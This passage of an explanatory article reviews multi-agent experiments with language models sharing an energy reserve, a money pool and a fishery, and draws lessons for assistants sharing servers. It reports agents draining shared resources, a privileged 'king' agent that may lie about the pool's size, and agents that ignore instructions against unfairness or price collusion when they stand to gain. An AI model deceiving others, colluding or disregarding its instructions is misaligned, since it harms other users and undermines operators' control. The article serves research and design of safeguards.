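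The harm from overuse also appears late. If the group drew 11 kWh every night, the reserve would run out on the tenth night, ignoring wear on the equipment. The agents delayed this to between the 14th and 20th round on average, but they needed more than 90% of their emergency power in the second half of the run. Once empty, the reserve no longer refills by itself, so it could recover only if the agents contributed energy to it.

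Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either. The researchers also calculated that selfish but forward-looking households would preserve the reserve if they gave each later round 95% of the weight of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. Over twelve rounds, these weights reduce the value placed on future electricity to 54% and 28% of its present value, respectively.

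The models may have misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to plan, so this doesn't show that they are impatient. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, but GPT and Grok did no better.

The agents in the experiment could see the level of the reserve and the expected refill, and their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. They didn't know the level at which the reserve refills fastest or how much the others had drawn. The information they had and a general warning were not enough to prevent overuse. The experiment did not test a limit or a price, so its results don't show which would have worked better.

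*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader set of experiments in which warnings also failed. Agents told to behave fairly or not to collude on prices often disobeyed when they stood to gain and nothing in the environment enforced the instruction.

### One agent with more power

Borah's study shows the effect of an enforced limit more directly. In the basic game, four equal agents may each take up to $30 a round. In the other versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit as the others, or a "king", who may take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table combines the five runs of each of the six models named earlier.

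| Fourth agent | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average number of rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 27 of 30 | 11.5 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 |
| King | 7 of 30 | 4.5 |
| King who reports the size of the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 |

The boss and the king differ only in their titles and the limit. The limit decided the outcome for GPT-5, whose pool survived all five runs with a boss and none with a king.

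The limit was also much too high to protect the pool by itself, because four agents who each take $30 empty it in one round. A limit of $15 each would have made collapse impossible, because the group could take at most half of a full pool, and the rest would double, refilling the pool to $120.

Giving one agent more information did harm here. A boss has no more right to the pool than the other agents but can see what they left, and the pool lasted half as often with a boss as with equal agents. Whether lying added to the damage is less clear, because the difference between seven runs and four could easily be due to chance. Still, a rule that depends on the total is only as trustworthy as whoever reports the total, so the agent that benefits most from the others' restraint shouldn't be the one reporting it.

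### Agents that write their own limits

In Rehm's experiment, the agents could make binding rules for their fishery. They proposed laws as short programs, previewed their effects and voted on them. A law that passed took effect automatically in every later round. It could limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each figure in the table comes from 40 runs, five with each of the eight models.

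| Safe catch per round (the group needs 35) | Nobody starves, without laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row is encouraging but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The study's measure of overfishing also hardly changed, so the gain may have come more from sharing fish than from catching fewer. Catch limits were nevertheless the most common type of proposal, at 47% of the total, and about a third of them passed.

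A catch limit can't help much when the safe catch is too small to feed everyone. Here the safe catch of 28 units feeds only four of the five agents, so a law that protects the fish leaves at least one agent hungry. Adding a common stock of 100 units at the start raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. That stock could feed the fifth agent for 14 rounds, longer than the 12-round game, but the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. Letting the models reason for longer also raised the share to 27.5%, but every group that avoided starvation this way did so by expelling members.

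The agents were reluctant to name anyone who would lose out. In a follow-up test, Rehm asked models to vote on an expulsion law taken from one of the runs. The law got 8% of the vote when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second group mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had understood the law.

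Assistants that share a server may face a milder version of this problem. If the server can't handle everyone's essential requests, any limit needs a rule for whose requests wait. The operator should set this rule before a shortage, and spare capacity makes the decision much easier.

### From games to deployed assistants

Such games are most useful for revealing problems before a model's release. The programs in the study by Willis and colleagues are short enough to read and take little compute to test. The researchers ran each one through all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce in a seven-round game with four players. A developer could use the same method to find out whether a model's strategies permanently stop cooperating after one bad round. But testing in small groups is not enough, because Gemini's harvesting strategies worked well among four players and failed among 64.

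The games are much weaker evidence of how often deployed assistants will cause such harm. The game instructions describe the shared resource and how the agents' choices affect it. An assistant that fetches web pages usually gets a task and no information about other users. It might take less than the agents in these games because it isn't trying to maximise a score, or more because its instructions don't mention that others need the server.

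Some of the failures depend on the prompt. Willis and colleagues asked for selfishness in half of their prompts, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to protect its own electricity supply. Even a single word made a difference in the harvesting game, where strategies prompted with the word "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those prompted with "altruistic" or "benevolent".

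Most of the models in the newer studies are also small and inexpensive, which limits what we can conclude about the most capable models, though companies may well choose cheap models for assistants that make millions of routine requests. The groups in the energy and power experiments consisted of copies of one model, while real services will mix different models, ordinary programs and people.

Most of these games also leave out rules that apply to deployed systems, where server operators can refuse requests. Users may keep an assistant they like even if another gets slightly better results, but Willis and colleagues left out this loyalty and the cost of switching. Their simulation therefore shows where imitation would lead but not how quickly.

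For a developer choosing between a limit and a price, the most useful next experiment would test both on the same agents. With the energy reserve, some runs could have a nightly limit for each household, others a charge that rises as the reserve falls, and the rest both. Varying how fast the reserve refills without telling the agents would then show which rule works best when the estimated refill rate is wrong.
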